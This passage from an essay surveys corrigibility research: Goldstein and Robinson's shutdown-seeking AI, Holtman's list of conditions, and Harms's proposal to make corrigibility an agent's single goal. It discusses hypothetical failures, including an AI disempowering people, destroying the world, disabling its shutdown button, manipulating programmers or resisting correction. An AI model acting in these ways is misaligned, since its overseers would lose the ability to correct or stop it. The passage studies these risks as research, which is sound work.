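This reply works if people survive the first attempt and understand what went wrong. Disturbing pictures meet that test, but a threat to a power station might not. Goldstein and Robinson mention some bad cases in their footnotes. An AI that expected only one chance to shut down might try to disempower people first, though Goldstein and Robinson think it would do better to make a reasonable attempt at shutdown. An AI that regarded every copy of itself as the same individual might try to destroy the world to make sure every copy was gone.

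How much condition 3 matters seems to depend on whether the agent can reach the button. If it can, a breach usually leaves the agent switched off and some work unfinished. If it can't, the agent has to act through people, which is the danger the 2015 paper described. Goldstein and Robinson's design deliberately puts the button out of reach, so it relies on people building the obstacles well.

The argument makes some failures of Holtman's agent look less serious. When the agent takes a good bet that comes with an arm that presses the button, the worst result is an early shutdown. But the argument doesn't apply where the agent is as willing to disable the button as to press it, because disabling it breaks condition 2.

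Goldstein and Robinson also accept that their AI may resist if people try to remove its shutdown goal. They say their approach doesn't require corrigibility. An AI could therefore be easy to switch off but hard to correct, which is a reason not to treat the shutdown conditions as a full account of safety or corrigibility.

### A list or a single concept

The 2015 paper presents the five conditions as a minimum, and in his 2021 survey Holtman took this as an invitation to add more. He wrote that an agent that fails one condition is definitely not corrigible, but an agent that provably meets all of them may still fall short. His condition 6 is one addition. On this view, finding a case like the factory where people fight back is normal progress, because it shows what the next condition should cover.

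The drawback is that the list has no obvious end. In 2020, Holtman wrote that the literature on stop buttons had identified many remaining concerns. Someone who claims that an agent meets every condition is then claiming only that it avoids the failures people had thought of by a certain date.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wants to replace the list with one goal. In *0. CAST* (2024), he argues that training an agent to have corrigibility as one of many desirable properties is likely a bad idea. He thinks obedience, openness, caution and willingness to be shut down all follow from a single, fairly simple concept, and that designers should make it the agent's only fundamental goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), Potham and Harms describe that goal as empowering designated people to guide, correct and control the system.

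Harms accepts the items in the 2015 paper as tests, since an agent that manipulates its programmers or resists shutdown isn't corrigible, but he objects to using them as a target. An agent trained on separate rules may learn only those rules, and it would take luck for it to grasp what they have in common. He also thinks U_N and U_S describe the wrong thing, because both score the state of the world, while corrigibility concerns the relationship between an agent and the people it works for.

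One commenter on his proposal defended lists, arguing that each item limits how bad the agent's actions can be and guards against a different failure. If the designers get the single concept slightly wrong, a separate requirement to accept shutdown or keep side effects small may still prevent a disaster. The commenter asked what would happen if, for some strange reason, killing the commenter's parents made the AI more corrigible.

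The reply came from someone who had once written such a list but changed sides after long discussions with Harms. The reply argued that people can have their list by giving the items to the agent as standing orders. For example, they might tell it always to be honest with its operator, and a corrigible agent would obey. The agent would take up and drop other goals in the same way, just as a person who opens a door on the way to the kitchen doesn't turn back to reopen it if it swings shut behind them. If a standing order conflicted with corrigibility, the agent would put corrigibility first.

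That last rule leaves the commenter's objection largely unanswered. The commenter wanted protection in cases where the agent's idea of corrigibility is wrong, and an order that the mistaken idea overrides can't provide it. A list of equal goals has the opposite weakness, since any goal besides correction can give the agent a reason to resist correction. Nayebi's ranking is a compromise between the two, with several separate objectives and a fixed rule for which takes priority.

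Harms had described many kinds of corrigible behaviour and explained why each was useful, but another reader wasn't convinced that they all belonged to a single concept. If they don't, the target is still a list of separate behaviours. Even if they do, people need some way to tell whether a given agent has met the target, and for that Harms himself goes back to signs that can be checked one at a time, including the ones from 2015.
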